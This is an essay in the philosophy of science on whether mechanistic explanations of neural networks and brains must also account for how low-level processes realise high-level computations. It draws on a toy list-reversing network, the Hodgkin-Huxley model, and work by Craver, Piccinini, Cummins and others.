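# Must a mechanistic explanation account for how a mechanism realises a computation?

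## The question and the terms it is put in

A mechanistic explanation shows how the parts of a system act and interact to produce what the whole system does. Biologists explain the copying of DNA this way, and neuroscientists hope to explain memory this way. When the whole system performs a computation and its parts also compute something, the explanation connects a familiar higher-level computation to a lower-level one that is usually much less familiar. It is unsettled whether the explanation must also show why the lower-level computation amounts to the higher-level one.

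McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) provide a convenient case in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to reverse lists of one to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The network's first half, the encoder, reads the list and turns it into a single vector, a fixed-length row of numbers. The second half, the decoder, receives only that vector and writes out the reversed list. The researchers trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every list in a test set not used in training.

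Such a network contains only numbers and arithmetic on them, with no letters and no first or last place. Suppose someone has traced all of this arithmetic and knows which units influence which, how strongly and in what order. They can tell from the outputs that it reverses lists. Do they also know why this arithmetic is list reversal? If not, is their explanation incomplete?

### A reverser small enough to check by hand

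A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation. To get that number, the unit multiplies the activations in the layer before by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, very often ReLU, which is max(0, n): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next. Training sets the weights beforehand. A procedure compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples and adjusts each weight slightly so as to shrink the error, over and over. (The letter reverser of McCoy and colleagues is recurrent, which means that it applies the same weights again at each letter, and its units are somewhat more elaborate than this.)

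A toy version needs no training. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, so that Q M Z enters as 17, 13, 26. Give the network three hidden units, which lie between input and output, and let each add two of the inputs:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_3, \quad h_2 = x_1 + x_2, \quad h_3 = x_2 + x_3$$

For Q M Z the hidden activations are 43, 30 and 39. Three output units then combine them with weights of plus or minus one half:

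$$y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - h_2 + h_3), \quad y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-h_1 + h_2 + h_3), \quad y_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3)$$

The outputs are 26, 13, 17, which is Z M Q. (ReLU changes nothing here, because every sum is positive.)

Those six equations give the complete wiring. Every hidden unit mixes two letters and influences all three outputs, so a diagram of the influences looks tangled. But we can still say why the network reverses lists. Each letter occurs in exactly two of the three sums, so adding those two and subtracting the third leaves twice the letter. The output weights do this to recover the third letter first, the second letter second and the first letter third. This argument follows from the wiring by algebra, but it doesn't appear in a list of which unit influences which. Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation that contains the wiring already contains the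 argument, or whether somebody still has to supply it.

### Mechanism, component, intervention

The definition of mechanism that philosophers cite most comes from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000), which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". In its example of DNA replication, the double helix unwinds and exposes slightly charged bases, complementary bases bond to these, and after further stages there are two helices. Philosophers in this tradition have mostly declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes. A loose definition is enough here: a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions produce or make up a phenomenon.

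The word "organised" matters because what a mechanism does depends on how its parts are arranged. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass is the sum of its grains' masses however they are arranged, with a mantle clock, whose parts have to sit and move in particular relations to one another. The toy reverser is like the clock because its output also depends on how its parts are connected. Swapping the weights from the first two hidden units to the first output makes it turn Q M Z into M M Q instead of Z M Q.

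*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) argues that this vocabulary fits even something that exists only as mathematics. Its example is the Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A Turing machine that no one has built still has a tape and a processing device with functions and an organisation, and what these do together explains what the machine computes.

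A component is a part that contributes to the phenomenon. In a network it may be a unit, a layer, an attention head (a device in language models that moves information between positions in a text) or a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of change across several units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the obvious structural parts often don't match any meaningful role. They also doubt that each network has one correct division into parts. On their view, mechanisms are nested. The firing of a neuron is a simple activity in one explanation, and the explanation one level down describes how ion channels produce it.

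To find out what a part contributes, researchers intervene on it by setting it to a chosen value and observing what changes. If the value comes from a run on another input, they call this an interchange intervention. For example, suppose the toy reverser runs on Q M Z, but we set the second hidden unit to 3, the value it would have for the list A B C. The first output becomes 39.5, which doesn't correspond to any letter. If we instead start from the original activations for Q M Z and lower the first and second hidden units by 16 each, the outputs are 26, 13, 1, or Z M A, exactly as if the list had been A M Z. So the first letter does have its own component in this network, but it is a direction across two units, which someone testing only single units would miss.

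A constitutive explanation accounts for what a whole does by describing the organised activities of its parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes it from etiological explanation, which cites earlier causes. For example, how people encode memories of events is a constitutive question, while how children develop the capacity to recall them is an etiological one.

### Computation, algorithm, realisation

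"Computation" is harder to define. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat "computational model" as a concept with clear examples (automata, Turing machines, Python programs) but no sharp boundary, which seems sensible. Here, a computation takes inputs to outputs by a rule, and an algorithm is a step-by-step way of doing so. There are several algorithms for reversing a list of letters. One is to read the list from the end and copy each letter, and another is to stack the letters and then take them off the top.

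The high-level computation is the one being explained, such as reversing a list. The low-level computation is the process that carries it out, such as arithmetic on vectors. Realisation, which many authors call "implementation", is the relation between the low-level process and the high-level computation it carries out, or amounts to. An account of the realisation explains why a process organised in this way carries out that computation, not just that it does. For the toy reverser, the argument about sums that cancel is such an account.

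The question is usually framed using three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system, which the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. The computational level gives the function that the system computes and the reason for computing it. The algorithmic level gives the representations and the steps, and the level of hardware implementation gives the physical parts. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, combines Marr's scheme with the philosophy of mechanisms. On his reading, the computational level states what needs explaining, and the two levels below it together make up the mechanism, with physical parts realising algorithms and algorithms realising computations. A system can also be described at more than three levels. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing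 for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, describe a network they designed with two algorithmic levels between its function and its weights. Each additional level again raises the question of how one level realises the level above it.

### Four questions that run together

People who ask how a network reverses a list may want any of four things.

They may want to know whether the components interact as someone claims, for example whether a particular direction in the encoder's vector drives the decoder's first letter. They can answer this by intervening, and it is the same kind of question as a physiologist's question about which nerve drives which muscle.

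Researchers may want to know whether the low-level process realises the high-level computation. Correct outputs are partial evidence. The networks of McCoy and colleagues were trained on 50,000 of the roughly 321 million possible lists of one to six letters, so they cannot have succeeded on new lists by storing the old ones. But correct outputs do not show which algorithm the networks use, or whether anything inside them corresponds to "Q is in first place". To test for such a correspondence, McCoy and colleagues wrote a formula that builds a vector from each letter and its position (a tensor product representation), and fed the resulting vectors to the decoder in place of the encoder's own. Even in the worst of the ten copies of the network, the decoder produced the right list 99.98% of the time. This is strong evidence that the encoder's vectors represent each letter together with its position.

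A further question is why a process with this organisation realises that computation. We can answer this completely for the toy reverser. For the trained one, the formula gives a good part of the answer, because it shows how a row of numbers can hold an ordered list. It does not show how the decoder's arithmetic takes the letters out in the opposite order, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that it does. They leave to future work how networks build vectors of this form with the operations available to them, and compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather but does not study how feathers grow. They also leave open how later parts of a network process these vectors.

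People may also want to know how training produced the organisation, which McCoy and colleagues name as another matter for future work. This is a different question from why the system reverses lists, though the two are easy to confuse. The toy reverser was never trained, and that does not weaken the account of why it reverses lists. A full record of every adjustment that training made to a network's weights could still leave a reader with no idea why the final weights reverse lists.

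The dispute is about explaining why a process realises a computation, which the literature does not usually separate from the claim that it does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead separates finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour from interpreting that part afterwards. Smolensky and colleagues distinguish how training produces a capacity, how networks actually exercise it, and how it is even possible that they have it. The last question comes closest to asking why a process realises a computation, but one can show that some network could do a thing without explaining why a given network does it.

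Van Bree comes close to the dispute in writing about neuroscience. Suppose that experimenters have found which brain regions take part in understanding a sentence, have shown by stimulation that each matters, and have worked out the order in which they act. He denies that this is yet a mechanism, because no one has said how the parts within the regions interact to carry out the computation. He therefore requires more than a causal pathway. It is less clear that he would require anything further once the parts and the algorithm were both specified, since he holds that no conceptual vagueness then remains about how the computation arises.

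### Why networks make the question pressing

The question is easy to put off in the study of brains because so much data is missing. Geiger and colleagues begin by imagining scientists who can record any neural activity in any detail and alter it at will. According to a long line of authors that includes Marr, these scientists would still have a good deal of work to do before they could explain thought. Researchers who study artificial networks are close to this situation. They can inspect and change every weight and activation, and the only limit Geiger and colleagues mention is the computing time the tools need.

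Mechanistic interpretability is the field that uses this access. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe its main method as a kind of reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. They have to work backwards because developers design the training process rather than the mechanisms, and in almost all cases do not understand what the training has produced. Size is an obstacle in the largest models, but hardly in a network that reverses six letters. If a complete trace of such a small network leaves something unexplained, more measurement will not explain it.

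One answer is that an explanation may stop once it has shown the interacting components, as explanations in molecular biology stop at molecules. Machamer and colleagues hold that to describe the mechanism for a phenomenon is to explain it, but they were writing about molecular biology and neurobiology and left cognitive mechanisms as an open question. A second answer is that the realising relation needs its own explanation, which shows why operations on vectors with a certain structure amount to operations on symbols. A third is that a causally faithful mapping is explanation enough. On this view, once interventions on the network match interventions on a simpler model of the computation, a relation that Geiger and colleagues call causal abstraction, there is no further fact about realisation to explain.

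## The view that an explanation may stop at interacting components

Molecular biologists don't usually argue separately that what a cell's molecules do amounts to what the cell does. Someone who would end an explanation of a computation at the interacting components can reasonably ask why computations should need such an argument.

### Where a field stops explaining

Machamer and colleagues define entities as the things that act, such as a receptor or a DNA base, and activities as what those things do to bring about change, such as binding, bending or repelling. In their example, something penicillin does makes pneumonia disappear, and naming penicillin alone leaves that out. They picture a mechanism as a chain, A → B → C, in which each arrow stands for an activity. The explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for. Filling every gap makes the description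 continuous from the starting conditions to the end, and this continuity makes the process intelligible. They do not require a further statement of why the chain amounts to the phenomenon.

Because mechanisms are nested, each activity may have a mechanism of its own. An explanation bottoms out when it reaches parts and activities that the field accepts as basic for its purposes. For molecular biology in 1999, Machamer and colleagues list large molecules, smaller molecules and ions, and four kinds of activity: mechanical ones such as turning and fitting, electrochemical ones such as attraction and bonding, energetic ones such as diffusion, and occasionally electromagnetic ones such as the conduction of nerve impulses. Biologists rarely continued down to the quantum mechanics of the chemical bond. Some neurobiologists stop much higher, at the behaviour of whole organisms. The stopping point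 also changes over time. Seventeenth-century mechanical philosophers worked with pushes and collisions, and chemists and electricians later added new kinds of activity.

Bottoming out concerns how far down an explanation goes. This is a separate question from whether an explanation must also justify the step between two levels that it includes. An appeal to molecular biology here works only if that step is trivial, and it is very nearly trivial in the textbook cases.

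### How a nerve cell fires

An action potential is the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid outside. During the pulse, this voltage rises rapidly to about +35 millivolts, drops below its resting value and then returns to it.

The pulse reaches a stretch of membrane when the neighbouring stretch has already become less negative. Sodium channels are proteins that span the membrane, and each contains a corkscrew-shaped piece with evenly spaced positive charges. The change in voltage repels these charges, the corkscrew turns, and a pore opens. Machamer and colleagues add that, as the protein bends, a hairpin-shaped piece moves into the pore, and the pattern of charges on it makes the channel selective for sodium. Sodium ions are positively charged and more concentrated outside the cell,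 and the negative interior attracts them, so they flow in. That makes the inside less negative still, which opens more channels, so the voltage rises steeply once it starts to rise. It falls again because the sodium channels shut and potassium channels open, letting positive potassium ions flow out.

A reader who accepts all of this may still ask why an inflow of sodium amounts to a rise in voltage. The voltage across a membrane depends on how much charge sits on each side, and sodium ions carry charge. A typical membrane has a capacitance of about one microfarad per square centimetre, so a rise of 105 millivolts takes a net inflow of about a ten-millionth of a coulomb per square centimetre, or roughly 6,500 sodium ions per square micrometre. "Charge" means the same thing for one ion as for the whole cell. The description of the parts therefore already contains the terms needed to describe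 the whole, and deriving the second from the first takes little more than addition.

### Equations that fit without explaining

The history of the same example gives mechanists a further argument. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current *I* across the membrane:

$$I = C_M \frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

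The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current carried by other ions. Each *G* is the membrane's maximum conductance for that current, and each bracket is the difference between the voltage and the value at which that current would stop. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* change with voltage and time, and determine the fraction of the maximum conductance available at a given moment. One can use this equation to derive the pulse's shape, its speed and the period afterwards in which the cell is harder to excite.

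Hodgkin and Huxley nevertheless denied that they had explained the action potential, and Craver agrees in *When mechanistic models explain*. They chose the expressions *n*⁴ and *m*³*h* because these fitted the measured curves. *m*³*h* can be read as the probability that three particles are in place and a fourth is not blocking the way. Hodgkin and Huxley had something like this in mind, but they wrote that the equations' success was no evidence for it. Other equations would have fitted equally well. Craver compares the model to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicts where the planets will appear without describing what moves them. The explanation came later, when researchers found the channels and worked out how they open and close. Until about 1973, prominent biophysicists at meetings would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications.

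Craver also points out that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" are often filler terms, which mark the place of an activity without specifying it. They are harmless while everyone remembers that something is missing, or when the field already knows what it is. A description with gaps of this kind is a mechanism sketch, whether or not filler terms hide them. Mechanists therefore have a good answer to many complaints that an account of realisation is missing. Someone who says that a network "represents" the order of the letters has used a filler term, and the formula that McCoy and colleagues found for their encoder's vectors replaces a good part of it. On this view, the original statement left out an ordinary part of the mechanism, which can be supplied without a special kind of explanation.

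*What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* offers a rival reading of the 1952 model. On this reading, Hodgkin and Huxley left out molecular detail on purpose, and this is how the model explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. If so, showing how the small events add up is itself explanatory, and a list of channels and their activities would not show this. A mechanist can accept this by counting the way the events add up as part of the mechanism's organisation. Both sides would then agree that an explanation needs a step from parts to whole, but disagree about whether that step ever requires anything beyond the terms that describe the parts.

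### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Much of what a nerve cell contains has nothing to do with its action potentials, so mechanists need a way to tell which parts are components of the mechanism. The best-known test is Craver's mutual manipulability. Povich and Craver state in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that a part and its activity belong to the mechanism if one can change what the whole does by intervening on the part's activity, and can also change the part's activity by manipulating what the whole does. Sodium channels pass this test because the poison tetrodotoxin prevents action potentials by blocking the flow of sodium through the channels, and setting off an action potential makes the channels open.

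Passing the test is sufficient for a part to belong to a mechanism, but not necessary. The walls around the pistons of a car engine belong to its mechanism, though they do not change as the engine runs. Some parts also fail the test because they are redundant, so changing one of them has no effect on the whole.

A part may pass the mutual manipulability test and still be a bad choice for an explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines cutting a neuron into four large chunks from one end to the other. Exposure to a neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, then the third, then the fourth, which releases neurotransmitter. This model has organised parts and real causal connections, and its chunks seem to pass the test, but no neuroscientist would accept it as an explanation. Mechanists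 answer that a good model must divide a system at its natural joints and at the right level of detail. Franklin-Hall replies that nobody has yet stated these standards exactly enough to exclude the bad models.

The choice of parts matters even more for a computation, as the toy reverser from the previous section shows. Its three hidden units all pass the mutual manipulability test, and dividing the hidden layer into these units gives the tangled diagram in which each unit influences all three outputs. But one can also divide the layer into three directions:

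| Direction | Units that rise together | Input that sets it | Output it drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | first and second | first | third |
| Second letter | second and third | second | second |
| Third letter | first and third | third | first |

Any state of the hidden layer is a combination of these three directions, each of which affects only one output. With the parts chosen this way, a description of which components influence which already shows a list being reversed.

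This is probably the best case a mechanist can make about computation. The account of the sums that cancel seemed to add something only because the units were the wrong components, and with the right ones it adds hardly anything. An opponent will ask how anyone finds the right ones. In the toy network it was easy, because we knew that there were three letters to keep apart and looked for a direction for each. One could call that a sensible way of discovering components, or one could say that we used the account of the realisation to choose them, which makes its role harder to notice.

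### Where explanations of cognition should stop

For Machamer and colleagues, where an explanation bottoms out depends on the field's interests. Bechtel (2022) wants a firmer criterion. In *Reductionistic Explanations of Cognitive Information Processing*, he argues that explanations should bottom out at the level where the specific kinds of work being done account for the features of the phenomenon. He argues that for cognition this is the level of chemistry.

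He argues against the picture of the brain as a system of electrical switches, in which all neurons work in much the same way and differ mainly in their connections. Many neurons do not fit this picture. Some release neuropeptides, which spread well beyond the synapse (the junction between two neurons) and act on any cell with a suitable receptor, sometimes by changing which genes the cell expresses. Others release monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin, which can alter how a circuit processes information without changing its connections. So a complete map of the connections would not show what the circuit does with its inputs.

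Bechtel contrasts this with artificial networks, where each node adds up its incoming activity and responds to the sum. If nervous systems worked like that, he writes, neuroscientific explanations could bottom out in a description of how neurons connect into networks. By his criterion, an explanation of an artificial network that reverses lists may stop at activations and weights and need not go on to the transistors in the computer. This is an inference from what he wrote about brains, but it gives the mechanist a principled reason to stop where researchers who study networks usually stop.

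But the criterion settles only how far down the explanation has to go. Two people can agree that the weighted sums produce the result and still disagree about whether one must also explain why those sums reverse a list.

### Computing as one thing that mechanisms do

In 2011, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver extended the framework to computation by proposing that functional and computational descriptions are mechanism sketches. A psychologist who says that memory involves storing and retrieving items has described what some parts must do but left out most of the structure that does it. As neuroscientists fill in the structure, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. On this view, computational explanation is a kind of mechanistic explanation, and no separate realm of programs needs to be connected to the physical world.

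Piccinini later developed this into a mechanistic account of computation. *No computation without implementation?* (Kuokkanen 2022) summarises it as the view that a physical computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. The vehicles are the states the system works on, such as the bits in a laptop. The rule maps inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs, and the system need not represent it. "Function" has the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make noise, though it does both. This sense of function lets Piccinini say that a broken calculator miscomputes, and that planets and stomachs do not compute, even though one can write equations for them.

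Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, uses two of Piccinini's examples to explain medium independence, the least familiar part of the definition. One can build a mousetrap from springs, from a laser detector that drops a cage, or from a hole under a piece of cloth with cheese on it. It is not medium-independent, because every version has to catch a mouse. An exponentiator takes two values, *X* and *Y*, and returns *X* to the power *Y*. It can also be built in many ways, but it is medium-independent because the values themselves can be voltages, cogwheel positions or anything else with enough distinguishable states.

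On this account, computations have parts, as cells do. A memory register consists of logic gates, small devices that combine bits according to simple rules, and the register's behaviour follows from what the gates do and how they connect. A gate in an ordinary computer consists of transistors, but a single transistor does not compute anything. Computational explanation therefore stops at the gate, although an engineer can go on to explain physically how the gate works.

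Critics have objected that this makes every computational explanation second-rate. Fuentes reports a dilemma posed by one of them, Haimovici: mechanists who leave out the physical medium have only a sketch, but if they include it, their description no longer applies to other media, which is what made it computational. Fuentes replies that there are higher-order mechanisms, whose components are general types such as the logic gate. Systems made of very different materials can share the causal properties of a gate. Two higher-order mechanisms are of the same type when the same general components interact in the same organisation, so an explanation can be complete at that level without specifying the physical medium.

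Something similar seems possible for neural networks, where the general component would be the unit that adds weighted inputs. The six equations of the toy reverser would then be a complete explanation of a higher-order mechanism rather than a sketch.

### Trained networks as mechanisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend studying complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Biologists break a behaviour down into sub-functions (decomposition), assign these to parts (localisation) and sometimes build the system up again from what they have learned (recomposition). Kästner and Crook illustrate all three steps with Chris Olah and colleagues' investigation of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images.

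Olah's team generated, for each neuron in the early layers, an image that excites it as much as possible, and used these images to sort the neurons into families. Some neurons seemed to detect curves, and the researchers traced their connections back to the input to see what fed them. To rule out that these neurons respond only to certain curved objects, the team tested them with artificial images and found that they respond to curves regardless of colour and fill. The whole circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but the team summarises it briefly, saying that filters for simple oriented patterns feed rough line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a network by hand to follow this scheme, and its responses closely resembled those of the trained circuit. Kästner and Crook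 regard this rebuilding as a severe test of the hypothesis, meaning one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed.

Few readers will feel that this explanation lacks an account of realisation, because they can easily supply one themselves. The account is that a curve consists of short, nearly straight pieces whose angle changes gradually, so a unit that responds to the right arrangement of line detectors will respond to curves. Readers can supply this because the summary describes the components as line detectors, and lines and curves are both geometric. They would be unlikely to think of it if they were given only the 50,000 parameters as bare numbers. The explanation does stop at interacting components, but the researchers have already described those components by what they detect.

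Marcin Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the same case and acknowledges where the framework fits badly. Strict mechanists require a complete explanation, with no gaps or placeholders at any relevant level. Most neural networks are simulated on ordinary computers that multiply arrays of numbers, and no physical object in the machine corresponds to a given unit. Some specialised hardware is an exception. Rabiza therefore concedes that analyses of networks are not causally complete and should count as mechanism sketches. He considers sketches good enough for explaining AI systems because the details of the chip seldom matter.

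The concession is less damaging than it sounds, but it shows that calling an explanation a "sketch" misidentifies the problem of realisation. A sketch lacks lower-level structure. If someone understands every sum in the letter reverser but cannot see why the sums reverse a list, a description of the chip will not help. Another of Rabiza's concessions is closer to the problem. Following the philosopher Kathleen Creel, Rabiza distinguishes knowing a system's parts and their relations from knowing the high-level rules that govern its overall behaviour, and grants that breaking a network into its constituent functions does not fully provide knowledge of those rules.

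### Bridges between descriptions

Mechanists usually present their approach as an alternative to an older theory of reduction, on which scientists derive the laws of a higher-level science from more basic laws. But they probably cannot abandon all of the older theory. If a mechanism as a whole does the same thing as its organised parts, then each higher-level causal connection must be identical with causal connections at the lower level. When scientists describe the two levels in different vocabularies, nobody can recognise this identity from the descriptions alone. They also need bridge principles, which link the causal terms of one vocabulary with those of the other. These principles were part of the older theory, and an explanation that needs them contains more than interacting components.

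A mechanist may accept this. Povich and Craver say that one can describe the same object as a whole that does something or as an organised collection of parts that do various things. The two descriptions then concern one thing, and a mechanist can add that we need evidence for an identity but not an explanation of it. Once we know that lightning is an electrical discharge, it is odd to ask what makes it one. For the action potential, the bridge principle is that membrane voltage is a matter of separated charge, which physics already supplies.

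But Povich and Craver draw a distinction that makes the analogy with molecules less helpful to the mechanist. They reserve "mechanistic level" for the relation between a whole and its parts, such as a cell and one of its channels. They take Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementation levels to be three ways of describing the same whole. If they are right, list reversal is not related to the vector arithmetic as a cell is related to its channels. Kuokkanen makes the same point about hardware, where a transistor circuit realises a logic gate but is not a part of it. On this view, dividing wholes into ever smaller parts cannot connect the arithmetic with the reversal.

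This raises the question of whether computation and physical parts fit into one hierarchy. Piccinini thinks a mathematical description of a physical system is abstract only in that it mentions some properties and omits others, as the word "pineapple" omits the fruit's molecules. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Oron Shagrir, whose criticism Kuokkanen discusses, think a view of this kind puts computational and physical properties in a single hierarchy. They prefer two hierarchies related by implementation. In a single hierarchy, they argue, the computational description becomes redundant once we have the full physical one, yet scientists value computational descriptions even when they know the physical details. They also think a single hierarchy makes it hard to see how different media could realise the same computation.

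Kuokkanen finds neither argument decisive. Researchers leave out details for many reasons besides ignorance, such as to make a problem tractable or to capture something general, and two physically different systems may well share the thinner description. Kuokkanen's deeper objection is that leaving out details never produces a computational description. If we ignore the colour, size and weight of the transistors in a logic gate, we are left with a current that is sometimes strong and sometimes weak. That is still physical, and there are no 0s and 1s in it. To get those, people have to agree that a current in one range counts as 1 and in another as 0. That agreement is the relation of implementation, so the single hierarchy becomes two again.

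The agreement makes a real difference. Consider a device whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high counts as 1, the device computes AND: its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low counts as 1, the same device computes OR, because its output is now 1 whenever at least one input is 1. (Without any limits on such agreements, almost everything would compute almost anything.)

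Mechanists have two replies. They can say that the device's function settles whether it computes AND or OR, since its designers put it there to do one of these jobs. Kuokkanen considers a reply of this kind and answers that a function stated in mathematical terms may determine which computation the system performs, but not which physical properties implement it. Mechanists can also follow Fuentes and treat a gate as a component with its own causal properties, which many physical systems share, so that "gate" means more than what remains when one ignores the transistors. That seems right about the device's organisation, since its output depends on its inputs in the same pattern whatever its material. But it does not help to decide between AND and OR, because the device has the same effects on either reading.

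The toy reverser also depends on an agreement about how to number the letters. Its outputs of 26, 13 and 17 spell Z M Q only if we number the letters from A = 1. A reader who used that code for the inputs but numbered the outputs backwards, from A = 26 to Z = 1, would find that the network reverses the list and also replaces each letter with its mirror image in the alphabet.

Voltage and charge are both physical quantities, so anyone who knows what the ions in a nerve cell do can calculate what the cell does in the terms of the original question. But a description of a network's activations and weights does not include the terms "list", "letter" and "reverse". For a mechanist, well-chosen components connect that description to these terms, as the three directions nearly do in the toy network. A critic can answer that someone still has to say which activations count as which letter, and that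 this statement describes neither a component nor an interaction between components.

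## The view that the realising relation must itself be explained

Consider a process that works on four numbers arranged in a square. It leaves the left column as it is and replaces the right column with the left column minus the right. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 3\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix} \longrightarrow \begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ 3 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Anyone can do this by hand and predict the result for any other four numbers. Under one way of encoding letters as numbers, the process also reverses a list of two letters. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists have made demands that suggest an explanation of the reversal has to account for why subtracting one column from another turns A B into B A.

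### The gap in vocabulary

The argument for this view has three steps, which are easier to assemble from several authors than to find in any one of them.

1. Describing the high-level computation takes terms such as "symbol", "position" and "equality". A process reverses a two-letter list if the symbol that ends up in each position is the same as the symbol that began in the other. The low-level description mentions numbers, columns and subtraction, and has none of these terms.
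2. A complete list of the low-level interactions therefore doesn't state why they amount to the high-level computation.
3. To explain a computation is, among other things, to say why what happens in the system amounts to it. An explanation that stops at the list of interactions is therefore incomplete.

The gap matters because the same interactions can occur without any list reversal. Suppose A is the column (1, 2), B is the column (3, 1), and someone writes A on the left of the square and B on the right. The process performs the same subtraction as before, but because the letters are encoded differently, it leaves A unchanged and turns B into (−2, 1), which stands for neither letter.

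A mechanist can answer that whatever writes the letters into the square, and whatever reads them out, are also parts of the mechanism. Once we include those parts and fix a code for the letters, the description does settle whether the system reverses lists. But it settles this only in the way that the rules of chess settle which endgames White can win. The answer follows from the rules, yet someone who knows the rules may have no idea what it is or why. So the argument doesn't show that a complete low-level description omits a fact. It shows at most that the description omits a piece of reasoning, which people need if they are to understand the computation. (For the voltage of a nerve cell, the reasoning is a line of addition, so nobody misses it.)

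Opponents are most likely to reject the third step. Someone who thinks explaining a phenomenon just means describing what produces it will say that the reasoning is useful but not part of the explanation.

### Analysing a capacity

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, distinguishes two ways of explaining why a thing behaves as it does. One is to bring the behaviour under a general law. For example, we explain why some objects rise when released under water by noting that they are less dense than water and applying Archimedes' principle. The other is to analyse a capacity into simpler capacities whose organised exercise "results in or amounts to" exercising the original one. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker can do one small task and the tasks occur in a certain order. A person who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe whose individual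 instructions require no skill.

Cummins finds an analysis of a capacity more interesting when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one we are analysing, when they differ from it in kind, and when their organisation is complex. Analysing the noise of the circulatory system into the sounds of its parts explains little, because it only breaks a sound into other sounds. He finds automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, attractive for psychology because it offers a way to explain how a system solves logic problems in terms of capacities as simple as storing ones and zeros.

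In these interesting cases, the explanation depends mostly on the claim that the operations "amount to" the capacity being explained. It is obvious that an assembly line has produced a car, since the car is there at the end, but much less obvious that many operations on ones and zeros have solved a logic problem. Cummins expects that the wider the gap between the operations and the capacity, the more complex the organisation needed to close it. That is often right, but the square of numbers is a counterexample. Its organisation is a single subtraction, yet the gap in kind is as wide as ever, and the encoding closes it.

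In his 1975 paper, Cummins says little about how a system comes to have the simpler capacities. He writes that biologists ideally continue the analysis until "pure physiology takes over", and general laws then explain what remains. In later work he divides explanation by analysis into two steps, analysing the capacity and then finding out how the system instantiates the analysis. This later work is a precedent for asking about realisation, but not for the stronger claim that the answer must include something like a proof.

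The two steps can be done separately. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf proposes applying Craver's standards for good mechanistic models to other kinds of models. He argues that Cummins's analyses can meet these standards without dividing a system into components. If so, a psychologist may have a good analysis of a capacity and a neuroscientist a good list of components, while neither can explain how the analysis relates to the components.

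### Dependence that nobody has explained

One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does too. Once the encoding is fixed, the list in our square supervenes on the four numbers, since two squares with the same numbers hold the same list. But this doesn't explain why a square with these numbers holds that list.

Terence Horgan made this complaint about a larger question in *From Supervenience to Superdupervenience* (1993). Many materialists had hoped to state their view by saying that mental facts supervene on physical facts. Horgan pointed out that this is not enough, because people who reject materialism can accept a similar claim. G. E. Moore, for instance, held that a thing's goodness depends entirely on its natural properties but is not itself a natural property. Horgan concluded that materialists must also explain the dependence in terms a materialist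 can accept. He called supervenience with such an explanation "superdupervenience".

*Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience* disputes part of this, arguing that dependence of Moore's kind is not in itself incompatible with physicalism. But the dispute is about whether unexplained dependence threatens physicalism, a view about what the world contains. Nobody doubts that a neural network consists of ordinary physical things, so that view isn't at stake when someone asks why a network reverses lists. For networks, Horgan's argument supports, by inference, only the weaker point that a dependence can hold without exception and still call for explanation.

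Weiskopf, in *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*, states a similar standard for reducing psychology to neuroscience. A reduction should explain how the brain realises the kinds of thing that psychologists describe, so that we can see how and why the elements of the two sciences correspond. Listing which brain areas are active during which tasks would not be enough.

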